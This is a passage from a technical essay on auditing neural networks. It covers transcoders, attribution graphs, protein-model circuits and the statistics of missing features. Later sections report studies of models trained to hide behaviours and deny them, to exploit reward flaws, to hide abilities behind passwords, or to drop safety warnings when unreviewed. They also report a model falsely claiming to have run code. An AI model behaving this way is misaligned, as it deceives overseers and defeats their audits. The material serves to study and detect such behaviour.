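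Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether Gemma treats each pair as a unit. A common word pair resembles the repeated input in Olah's toy model, and a transcoder could memorise it to use fewer active features. The 75.6% shows that transcoders can make specific concepts easier to find and recognise, but it doesn't establish that the network uses a separate step for each pair.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features on broader concepts, using the 113 classification tasks on which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had tested SAEs. In every model, the best single neuron matched or beat the best single transcoder feature on average. A sensible search for a concept would include both neurons and transcoder features.

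### Transcoders for protein models

In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs and transcoders to ESM-2. They extracted features for whole proteins and for individual amino acids, without using labels in training. They then had Claude compare the features' activity with each protein's known properties, such as its family, function and location in the cell.

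MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* reports that the features most often tracked protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic and biosynthetic processes. One feature, for example, was described as tracking proteins that carry ions or amino acids across the cell's outer membrane. Many labelled features in *RumiFold*'s dictionaries also detected families. A feature for an enzyme's family may be active throughout the protein and reveal little about which residues form its active site.

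Bonnie Berger, the senior researcher on the project, hoped that transcoders would show how information changes from layer to layer and so reveal "the model's logic of thinking". Lius's article, *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, also quotes an outside biophysicist, James Fraser, who questioned how practical it is to use one AI system to interpret another and thought it very hard to work out what the features reveal. His doubt applies particularly to the labels, because they describe what activates a feature, which an SAE can also show, and don't test whether a connection between two features matches a step in ESM-2.

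*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) studies those connections. Its cross-layer transcoders for ESM-2 recovered 82 to 89% of the model's performance, so ESM-2 could have an ability that the transcoders don't capture.

The experiments on copied neurons covered only language models, but an auditor could repeat them on ESM-2. If a transcoder has no feature for active sites, the auditor could also search the neurons, singly and in small groups. That seems worth doing because in Hinjos and Urcelay's comparison, the best single ESM-2 neuron detected active sites better than the best SAE feature in both model sizes. If the transcoder has such a feature, the auditor could retrain the transcoder with another seed, compare its Jacobian with the layer's on enzymes left out of its training, and remove the feature to check whether ESM-2's predictions at active-site residues get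 worse.

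## What attribution graphs add

A transcoder breaks a network's computation into small steps, but to explain an answer, researchers also need to know which steps led to which others. An attribution graph shows this for one prompt and one output.

### Building a graph

Ameisen and colleagues begin by replacing every MLP in the network with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, leaving the attention layers in place. This replacement model makes small errors that build up from layer to layer, so its answer can differ from the original network's.

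Researchers then correct the replacement model for the prompt they are studying. They run the original network on that prompt and record how strongly each position attends to the others, the factors by which the network rescales its activations, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. They freeze the attention and rescaling at the recorded values and add the differences as error terms. On that prompt, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original.

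Freezing those parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so each feature's input is a sum of separate contributions. The nodes of the graph are the word fragments in the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell} \big(d_s^{(\ell)}\big)^{\!\top} J^{(\ell)}\, w_t.$$

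As in the formula for transcoders, $f_s$ is the source's strength, $d_s^{(\ell)}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $w_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J^{(\ell)}$ describes how the frozen attention and rescaling carry a vector from the source's position to the target's. The sum covers every layer at which the source writes before the target reads. The weight is therefore the source's strength multiplied by how well its contribution, once it arrives, matches the pattern that activates the target.

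Suppose an active-site feature receives 2.0 from a feature for a sequence pattern, 0.9 from one for an enzyme family, −0.4 from one for membrane segments and 0.5 from error terms. Its total input is 3.0, and the graph shows that most of this came from the sequence-pattern feature.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, then $N^2$ gives the influence along paths of two steps, $N^3$ along paths of three, and the total is

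$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The default settings reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.

The last step is to test the graph on the original network. The researchers change the strength of a group of features, often by reversing its sign, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They need this test because the corrected model could reach the same output through a different mechanism. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the earlier feature affected the later one. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later.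 The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, at the layers where the effect was largest, so a successful test supports the outline of a mechanism more than its details.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". Two of the main paths work in parallel:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | 59 is close to 57 | 59 ends in 9 |
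| Combine both numbers | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer. A third path, of intermediate precision, also contributes.

The results of the interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the features for a last digit disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

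No single feature in this graph stands for addition. In the smaller, 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues also studied, 2,931 features were prominent on two-digit sums. There is also a mathematical reason why one feature can't compute a sum in a single step. Suppose a feature's input is $g(a) + h(b)$, with separate contributions from the two numbers (any constant can go into $g$), and the feature is active when this is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then

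$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] > 0.$$

The same four terms can be regrouped as

$$[g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)] > 0,$$

so at least one of these brackets is positive too. The feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs an intermediate step, which in Claude consists of features for particular combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9".

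These combination features are part of a fairly general ability. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that the same 6-plus-9 feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

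A search for a single addition feature would miss this ability. The model's own explanation, that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, wouldn't reveal it either. Ordinary feature labels can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues, working only from examples of text, first mistook a 6-plus-9 feature for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. The graph reveals the ability because it starts from the correct answer and shows what produced it.

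### How much of the computation a graph covers

Without its error terms, the replacement model is a much less accurate copy of the original. The largest one for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, gave the same top prediction as the original on about 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues selected prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on easier text.

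Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt. Suppose every node receives 20% of its input from errors, and the output is two steps from the prompt. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. On one representative prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 and 0.61, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The separate transcoders tend to produce longer paths, with more places where errors can enter.

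Newer tools score higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Those are small models, and the test prompts differ, so the improvement over 0.61 doesn't measure progress on models like Claude. Even with a replacement score of 0.8, a fifth of the influence on the output comes from error terms.

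Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path can't be traced back beyond one. In one example, a user used scrambled, oddly capitalised text to ask Claude for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Transcoders tend to do worse on text unlike their training data, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a rare ability.

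Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their successes as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say that even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does. Researchers from five organisations later reproduced many of the findings on open models. In a joint account introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, they describe graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts, which don't directly show a general algorithm. A graph for 57 + 39 does not explain how the model adds numbers in general, and it splits the number helix into separate features for particular combinations.

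### Why attention moved the information

Attribution graphs also hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why the model attends to particular words. For example, Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that information moved from the earlier "Sally" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the list of options, but not how it determined that B was correct.

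Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. An attention head compares the activation $x_q$ at the position that receives information with the activation $x_k$ at each position that might supply it. Writing both activations as sums of SAE features splits the comparison into pairs of features:

$$x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; d_i^{\top} W d_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

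The matrix $W$ contains the head's weights. At the second "Aunt", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the calculation of attention scores, the model predicted common aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer.

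Because the extension uses SAEs instead of transcoders, the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study. The extension also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored other positions, which can matter because positions compete for attention. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space in which heads compare queries with keys into a few interpretable parts.

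Attention probably matters a lot in protein models, because residues far apart in the sequence can be close together in the folded protein.

### Circuits in protein models

*Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, August 2025) traced how ESM-2 predicts which residues touch in the folded protein. It used a related method, replacing features' strengths with their values from another input, on two proteins for which a small change in the input greatly changes the prediction. Revealing two more residues of a partly hidden sequence raised the prediction score from 0.02 to 0.58 for the enzyme MetXA, and revealing four more raised it from 0.06 to 0.86 for TOP2.

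The researchers had SAEs for eight layers, with 4,096 features each, which gave roughly 13 million feature-position pairs across about 400 positions. They looked for the smallest set of pairs that could keep 70% of the higher score while all the others took their values from the worse input. The smallest set they found had 2,401 pairs (0.022%) for MetXA and 1,801 (0.015%) for TOP2.

Many of the important features in an early layer responded to short sequence patterns, such as an isoleucine two positions further along. Later features responded to whole protein domains. Removing the early features weakened the later ones, so the model seems to use short patterns to recognise domains, and domains to predict contacts.

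An auditor who checked only the features labelled with MetXA's own domain would have missed most of the contribution from domain features in one layer. Removing those features eliminated about 10% of the score that the layer's features had to supply, while removing features labelled with other domains, such as one found in the enzyme DHFR, eliminated 38%.

The part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct was a problem here too. In one layer for TOP2, it was enough to give a score of 0.59, about the 70% threshold, with every feature set to its value from the worse input. Nainani and colleagues therefore left that layer out of their analysis.

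Researchers have also begun to trace circuits for other tasks and in other parts of protein models. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) traces how protein language models detect repeated stretches of sequence, using whole attention heads and MLPs, rather than features, as the circuit's components. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) follows features through ESMFold, which passes the output of ESM-2 through 48 further blocks to predict a structure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between activations in different blocks was 0.65, but between activations in the blocks and those in ESM-2 it was only 0.14. A circuit traced in ESM-2 alone may therefore reveal little about what the whole system computes.

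### Abilities the prompt does not bring out

All these studies began with something the model could already do. A graph works backwards from an output on a particular prompt, so it can explain an ability the model has just used. It will normally contain no path for an ability the model didn't use on that prompt. For example, a protein model might predict a hidden residue in one enzyme from its immediate neighbours, but use the active site to predict a residue in another. The graph for the first prediction would have no active-site path, even though the model can use active sites.

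The auditor could start from an output to which the model assigns a low probability. The graph would show what raised or lowered that output's score on this prompt. By default, though, graphs include only active features, and the features behind an unused ability may all be inactive.

Inactive features can matter even for the answer the model gives. In Claude, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer a question. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Such comparisons work well if the researcher has a prompt that brings out the other behaviour, but an auditor looking for an ability that nobody has yet seen doesn't have one.

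A missing feature is hard to interpret even when the model performs the task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it begins a line of poetry. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, and suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a line ending in "habit". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no features for the planned words, and the graphs couldn't show which.

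Reading connections directly from the weights seems to avoid the need for a prompt. But to reduce the interference in these connections, Ameisen and colleagues adjust each connection $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ according to how much the two are active together in a sample of text:

$$V'_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\mathbb{E}[f_j]}$$

If the two features are never active together in the sample, the adjusted connection is zero. This removes interference, but it also removes any real connection that wasn't used in the sample. The auditor has the same problem as before, with a sample of text instead of a single prompt.

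Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues similarly say that finding no problem in a model with their methods would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

### Tracing from an internal direction

An attribution graph can start from an internal feature or a linear probe as well as an output, because the edge formula works for any target with a direction $w_t$. An auditor could train a probe for active sites on ESM-2's activations, use the probe's direction as the target, and trace what contributed to its score on a particular residue.

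Attributing a probe's score to the model's features would help the auditor interpret a successful probe. Suppose the probe scores a catalytic histidine at 4.0. If 3.6 of this comes from a feature for histidine and 0.4 from everything else, the probe is mostly detecting the type of amino acid. If most of it comes from features for the enzyme family and for residues elsewhere in the active site, the model has probably combined the relevant information. In either case, the model's own prediction may not depend on the active site.

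Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found an internal target of this kind in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. One feature represented those flaws and was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the dialogue format. An auditor could therefore trace the inputs to this feature even in a dialogue where the model's answer seemed normal.

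An auditor who starts the graph from an internal direction does not need a revealing output, but must first find the direction. A linear probe can miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly, and the chosen input has to activate the direction. The graph shows only what contributes to the direction, so the auditor still needs an intervention to learn whether later layers use it.

### A missing memory circuit

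*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a missing circuit for a task that the model had carried out. The paper examines language models that store facts about a user between conversations. Its main system uses three operations: "Write" extracts facts from a conversation, "Manage" decides whether to add, update or delete a stored fact or leave it alone, and "Read" answers a question from the stored facts.

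The researchers built 200 attribution graphs for each operation in each of four Qwen-3 models, using a separate transcoder for every layer. On held-out prompts, they removed the ten features that recurred most often in the graphs and measured the change in the probability of the model's top prediction. The table gives the difference between this change and the change from removing random features in the same layers.

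| Parameters | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the smallest model, the effects for Write and Read were too small to distinguish from zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models learn to manage memories before they can reliably extract facts or use them. Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model from another family, showed the same pattern.

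But the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, could sometimes do these tasks. In the full system, it recalled 54% of the facts and answered 34% of the questions correctly. The researchers built graphs only for cases that another model had judged correct, so it had succeeded on every prompt they traced. An auditor who inferred from the missing circuits that it couldn't extract facts would have been wrong about those prompts. Mao and colleagues more carefully define "no detectable signal" as no detectable contribution through the MLP features they traced.

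Mao and colleagues also checked whether poor transcoders could explain the result. On 50 prompts per operation, the replacement for the smallest model gave the same top prediction as the original 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model, where the circuits did appear. They say this rules out transcoder quality as an explanation.

The check makes one explanation unlikely: that the small model's replacement fails to reproduce its answers on these prompts. How much more it establishes depends on whether the replacement included the error terms, which is unclear from the description of the check. If it did, close agreement is guaranteed by construction. If it didn't, 98.7% agreement is impressive, but the replacement could still reach the same prediction through a different computation.

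The check also covers only the next word fragment. For Write, the prompt ends just after the word "User", so the next word is usually a verb such as "likes" or "owns". A replacement could predict the verb correctly without extracting the rest of the fact.

Even if the transcoders are accurate, another possible explanation is that attention performs much of the computation, since both operations depend on finding the right words in the prompt and carrying them forward. The researchers held attention fixed both when they built the graphs and when they removed features, so they couldn't observe a change in what the model attended to.

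The circuit may also involve more than ten features. In the smallest model, the relevant features were spread over ten layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing 100 features instead of ten raised the effect for Write from 0.224 to 0.358. Another experiment on the smallest model counts somewhat against this explanation, because removing the Write and Read features that accounted for 80% of the influence in the graphs lowered the full system's recall only from 54.0% to 53.6%. However, full-system recall is not a very sensitive measure, since the same kind of removal lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's recall only from 83.8% to 79.4%, although its Write circuit had a very large effect in the main test.

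Whether the Write circuit appeared to be missing also depended on the format of the task. When Mao and colleagues used prompts from another memory system, which asks for keywords and a summary instead of sentences, Write had a sizeable effect even in the smallest model, though Read still had none.

Repeating the search on new samples would help an auditor judge such an absence. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2026) ran several circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 and two small Llama models while resampling the data, rewording the prompts and changing the settings. The circuits varied greatly, partly because the same component can matter on one input and hardly at all on another. Mao and colleagues combined 200 graphs and tested on separate prompts, so their result is less likely to be an accident of sampling. To find out how the small model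 extracts facts, they could remove the candidate features while letting attention respond, and check the whole extracted fact instead of its first word.

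## How much a missing feature should lower the estimate

Any of the four premises can be false, so a search that finds no feature doesn't prove that the network lacks the capability. It can still lower the estimated probability that the network has the capability, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change.

Let $C$ stand for "the network has the capability" and $N$ for "the search found nothing". The theorem gives one formula for the case where the capability is present and one for the case where it is absent:

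$$P(C\mid N) = \frac{P(N\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(N)}, \qquad P(\neg C\mid N) = \frac{P(N\mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)}{P(N)}$$

Dividing the left-hand formula by the other removes $P(N)$ and leaves a rule about odds:

$$\frac{P(C\mid N)}{P(\neg C\mid N)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{m}{s}$$

The miss rate, $m = P(N\mid C)$, is the share of capabilities known to be present for which the search finds no feature. The chance of finding nothing when the capability is absent is $s = P(N\mid \neg C)$. Their ratio, $m/s$, is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the empty search is no evidence. The closer it is to zero, the stronger the evidence that the capability is absent.

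Suppose for now that there are no false finds, so $s = 1$. An auditor who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. With a miss rate of 0.4, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of 29%. An auditor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 3.6 to 1, or 78%.

| Miss rate | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 29% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% |
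| 0.05 | 5% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 8% |

A miss rate of 0.4 is realistic, since Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs. The auditor needs a miss rate near 0.05 to lower the estimate from 50% to 5%, and about 0.006 to lower it from 90% to 5%.

### When the search finds too much

In practice $s$ is below 1 because a feature can match a concept by luck, and because a network can represent a concept without having the capability, as GPT-2 did with its circle of weekdays. In the second case, the search correctly identifies the concept, but the result is still misleading about the capability.

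Searching more widely lowers the miss rate but raises the chance of a false find. Suppose a search of one layer has a miss rate of 0.4 and a 2% chance of a false find, so the likelihood ratio for an empty result is 0.4/0.98, or 0.41. An auditor then searches 30 layers, which halves the miss rate to 0.2. If false finds are independent across layers, the chance of avoiding them all is $0.98^{30}$, or about 0.55. The new ratio is 0.2/0.55, or 0.37, so searching 30 times as many layers makes an empty result only slightly more informative.

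### Four premises that usually hold

The miss rate depends on how often the four premises hold. If each holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four hold in $0.9^4$, or about 66%, so the miss rate is about 0.34. An auditor whose estimate started at 50% would lower it to 26%. For a miss rate of 0.05, each premise would have to hold in nearly 99% of cases.

The four premises probably don't fail independently, though. A rare concept is less likely to get a feature in the dictionary, and people are less likely to have annotated it, so recovery and recognition may fail together. If each premise fails in 10% of cases, the miss rate could be anywhere from 0.10, if all four always fail together, to 0.40, if no two ever do.

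Overlapping failures lower the average miss rate but also make it a poor guide to any particular concept. Suppose 80% of concepts are common, with a miss rate of 0.05, and 20% are rare, with a miss rate of 0.8. The average miss rate is 0.2, which would lower an auditor's estimate from 50% to 17%. For a rare concept, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial features show how large this difference can be. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design missed 0.1% of them, so finding no feature would lower an auditor's estimate from 50% to about 0.1%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK missed 57%, and the same result would lower the estimate only to 36%. The other three designs missed more than 90%, so the estimate would fall only to about 48%.

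### Positive controls

An auditor can run the search on concepts that the model demonstrably uses and count how many the search misses, just as laboratories check a disease test on samples known to contain the disease.

The controls should resemble the target in whatever affects the miss rate, above all in rarity. For active sites, the auditor could choose other small functional sites that occur about as often in the dictionary's training data, and keep those where changing only the site alters the model's predictions as expected. People look harder for a feature when they know it ought to be there, so someone who doesn't know which concepts are controls should run the search, using the same cut-offs and the same effort for each concept.

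Estimating the miss rate convincingly takes many controls. With 13 misses among 32 boroughs, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.26 to 0.58, so an auditor who started at 50% could lower the estimate to anywhere from 21% to 37%. Even a search that found all 20 of its controls could have a miss rate of 0.14. To rule out a miss rate above 0.05 with 95% confidence, the auditor would need 59 controls with no misses.

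The estimated miss rate is also likely to be too low for hidden abilities, the cases that matter most, because of a selection problem that more controls won't fix. The auditor can use an ability as a control only if someone has already demonstrated it, and demonstrated abilities are probably easier to find than hidden ones.

### Agreement between searches

Agreement across layers, seeds and dictionary sizes is easier to measure than a miss rate, because it doesn't require a set of abilities the model is known to have. But repeated searches are not independent.

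Gerasimov and colleagues measured an average reappearance rate of 75%, but features tended to reappear either almost always or almost never. If each feature had an independent 75% chance of appearing in each dictionary, three dictionaries would all miss it less than 2% of the time. But if three quarters of features always appeared and the rest never did, three dictionaries would miss 25% of them, the same as one. The unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of word fragments compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The 75% average counts only features that at least one dictionary found, so features that every dictionary misses don't lower it.

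Disagreement between dictionaries doesn't directly measure the miss rate either. The dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues trained on little data shared few features with the full run, yet the best single feature for a chosen concept detected it about equally well in both. Two dictionaries can therefore contain different features and still pass the same positive controls. Disagreement is more useful as a warning that an empty search with one seed is weak evidence, as when the active-site feature appears with one seed but not another.

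### Planted features and behaviours

Instead of relying on known abilities, researchers can plant something and look for it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in tests on artificial activations, SAEs generally recover all the planted features only if those features are extremely sparse.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic test with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Some were active only when a more general feature was, as "golden retriever" would be with "dog". They gave the SAEs only 4,096 features because they expect a real language model to have more features than any dictionary. At least three quarters of the planted features therefore had no dictionary feature to themselves.

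The features the SAEs did learn were imperfect detectors. In the best design, dictionary features had an average F1 of about 0.88 against their best-matching planted features. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common planted features. All the planted features were single directions, so the form premise held by construction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that struggles under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same planted features to check whether other SAE tests track the true quality of the SAEs.

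Planting a hidden behaviour in a real language model tests the whole audit, including the person or program that interprets the features. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

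Giving the agent SAE features helped little overall, but it made a large difference in one case. In one version of a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the features and 8 of 16 with them. Features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the agent saw a relevant SAE feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it failed to recognise the feature's relevance and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

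The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, for miss rates of 0.49 and 0.78. Nobody knows which group a naturally hidden behaviour would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones.

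The protein auditor could use the same method, but couldn't apply these figures directly, because the auditor is looking for a named ability rather than an unknown behaviour. The auditor could fine-tune copies of ESM-2 to recognise invented sequence patterns of different rarities, confirm that they do, retrain the dictionaries and hand everything to a colleague for a blind search. Including some copies without a planted ability would give an estimate of $m$ and also of $s$, which ordinary positive controls don't provide.

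### Probes and behavioural tests

The same formula applies to other tests that can provide evidence of absence. A linear probe trained with labels usually has a lower miss rate than a dictionary. In *SynthSAEBench*, the probes detected an average of 97% of the occurrences of a common planted feature. But linear probes need enough labelled examples, and they miss nonlinear encodings.

Control tasks with random labels help with the opposite error. If a probe scores 0.85 on active sites and 0.80 when every combination of three neighbouring residues has a random label, most of its success probably comes from memorising sequences. If it scores 0.52 on the random labels, the real score is much more convincing. (Labelling single residues at random would be too easy a control, because there are only twenty amino acids.)

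An auditor whose probe has failed to find active sites can use a control task to test the probe itself. If a flexible probe learns the control task's random labels but not the active sites, it could extract at least some arbitrary information from the activations, so its failure on active sites is more informative. If it fails at both, the probe may be too weak or have too few examples.

Behavioural tests are the most direct, but they can miss an ability that the inputs don't bring out. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with five pairs of language models. One model in each pair had a hidden behaviour, such as leaving out warnings about danger, which appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. When the researchers tried ten ways of provoking the behaviour without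 that cue, the models that had it showed it no more often than the models that didn't. The likelihood ratio of a clean result was therefore close to 1, so an auditor who ran all ten tests would have learned almost nothing about whether a model had the behaviour.

### Fine-tuning with little data

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability when prompts fail. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model worked examples or writing the start of its answer worked moderately well, and adding vectors to its activations did not work.

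But fine-tuning can also teach a model an ability it didn't have. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations may teach behaviour that the model would never have produced by itself. The auditor therefore has to consider both whether the model succeeded after fine-tuning and how much training it needed.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this. Before the model trains on example $i$, record its loss $\ell_i$, which is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. After training, measure the average loss $L$ on new examples. The excess description length is

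$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

Suppose two models both start at 3 bits per answer and end at 0.5. The first reaches 0.5 after a single example, so its total excess over that final level is 2.5 bits. The second improves steadily over 100 examples, with an average excess of about 1.25 bits, so its total is about 125 bits. The first model probably had most of the ability already.

Experiments on language models support this reasoning. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, sometimes only a few bits from one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of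 it.

Random labels also give an excess description length near zero, because the model learns nothing from them that helps with new examples, so the auditor has to check that the model ended up good at the task. Early gains can also come from learning the format of the answers. If only one example in a thousand requires the ability, an improvement of 3 bits on that example adds 0.003 bits to the average, so the training examples should all require it.

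Kane and colleagues apply a similar idea to hidden behaviours. They train a randomly chosen share of a model's adjustable parameters on obvious examples of the behaviour, then compare the result with training all of them. In all five pairs of models, training 5% of the parameters was enough to make the model with the hidden behaviour show it more than its partner without it. Neither model learned the behaviour when the share was too small, and both did when it was too large.

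The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, claim to have run code when it had not, but no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 10% of the parameters clearly separated the false claims from the other two behaviours. Even with 5% trained, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for the false claims and 0% for the other two.

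This is promising for audits, though the models could already produce all these behaviours and differed only in how readily they did so. The test can also miss a planted behaviour. When Kane and colleagues compared behaviours within a model, without using its partner, 5% of the parameters brought out four of the five planted behaviours but not laziness, which was hard for every model to learn. The researchers have not yet compared the method with alternatives in a realistic audit.

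For a protein model, the natural comparison is a network of the same design trained from scratch on the same small set of enzymes. If ESM-2 learns to mark active sites from 50 examples and the new network can't do it from 5,000, ESM-2's earlier training clearly helped. But that training may have given it only general knowledge of proteins. A model trained on the same proteins without the enzymes would be a better comparison, but training one takes much more compute.

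If ESM-2 learned no faster than the new network, that would be fairly good evidence that ESM-2 lacks the ability. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a network can contain information but make little use of it when learning a new task, as Vafa and colleagues' work on Othello suggests.

An auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios of several failed tests only if the tests miss for unrelated reasons. If the ratios for a dictionary search, a linear probe and fine-tuning were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, their product would be 0.024, which would lower a 50% estimate to about 2%. But dictionary searches and linear probes both look for directions, so both miss a concept that has none. Once a well-trained linear probe has failed, a failed dictionary search adds very little evidence. Failed fine-tuning adds more, because fine-tuning doesn't require the concept to have a direction.

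### What inventories find

All these alternatives require the auditor to decide in advance what to test, because they need labels for the probe, prompts for the behavioural test, or examples for fine-tuning. An inventory of features can reveal something nobody thought to look for, which is Peng, Movva and colleagues' main argument for SAEs.

In one example, researchers trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers each headline attracted, and had a language model describe them. These descriptions served as hypotheses about what attracts readers, and they held up better than hypotheses from other methods, including asking a language model directly. In another case, researchers found features of chatbot answers that predicted which answers people preferred in data used to train chatbots. People often favoured toxic answers and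 marked down answers that emphasised environmental sustainability.

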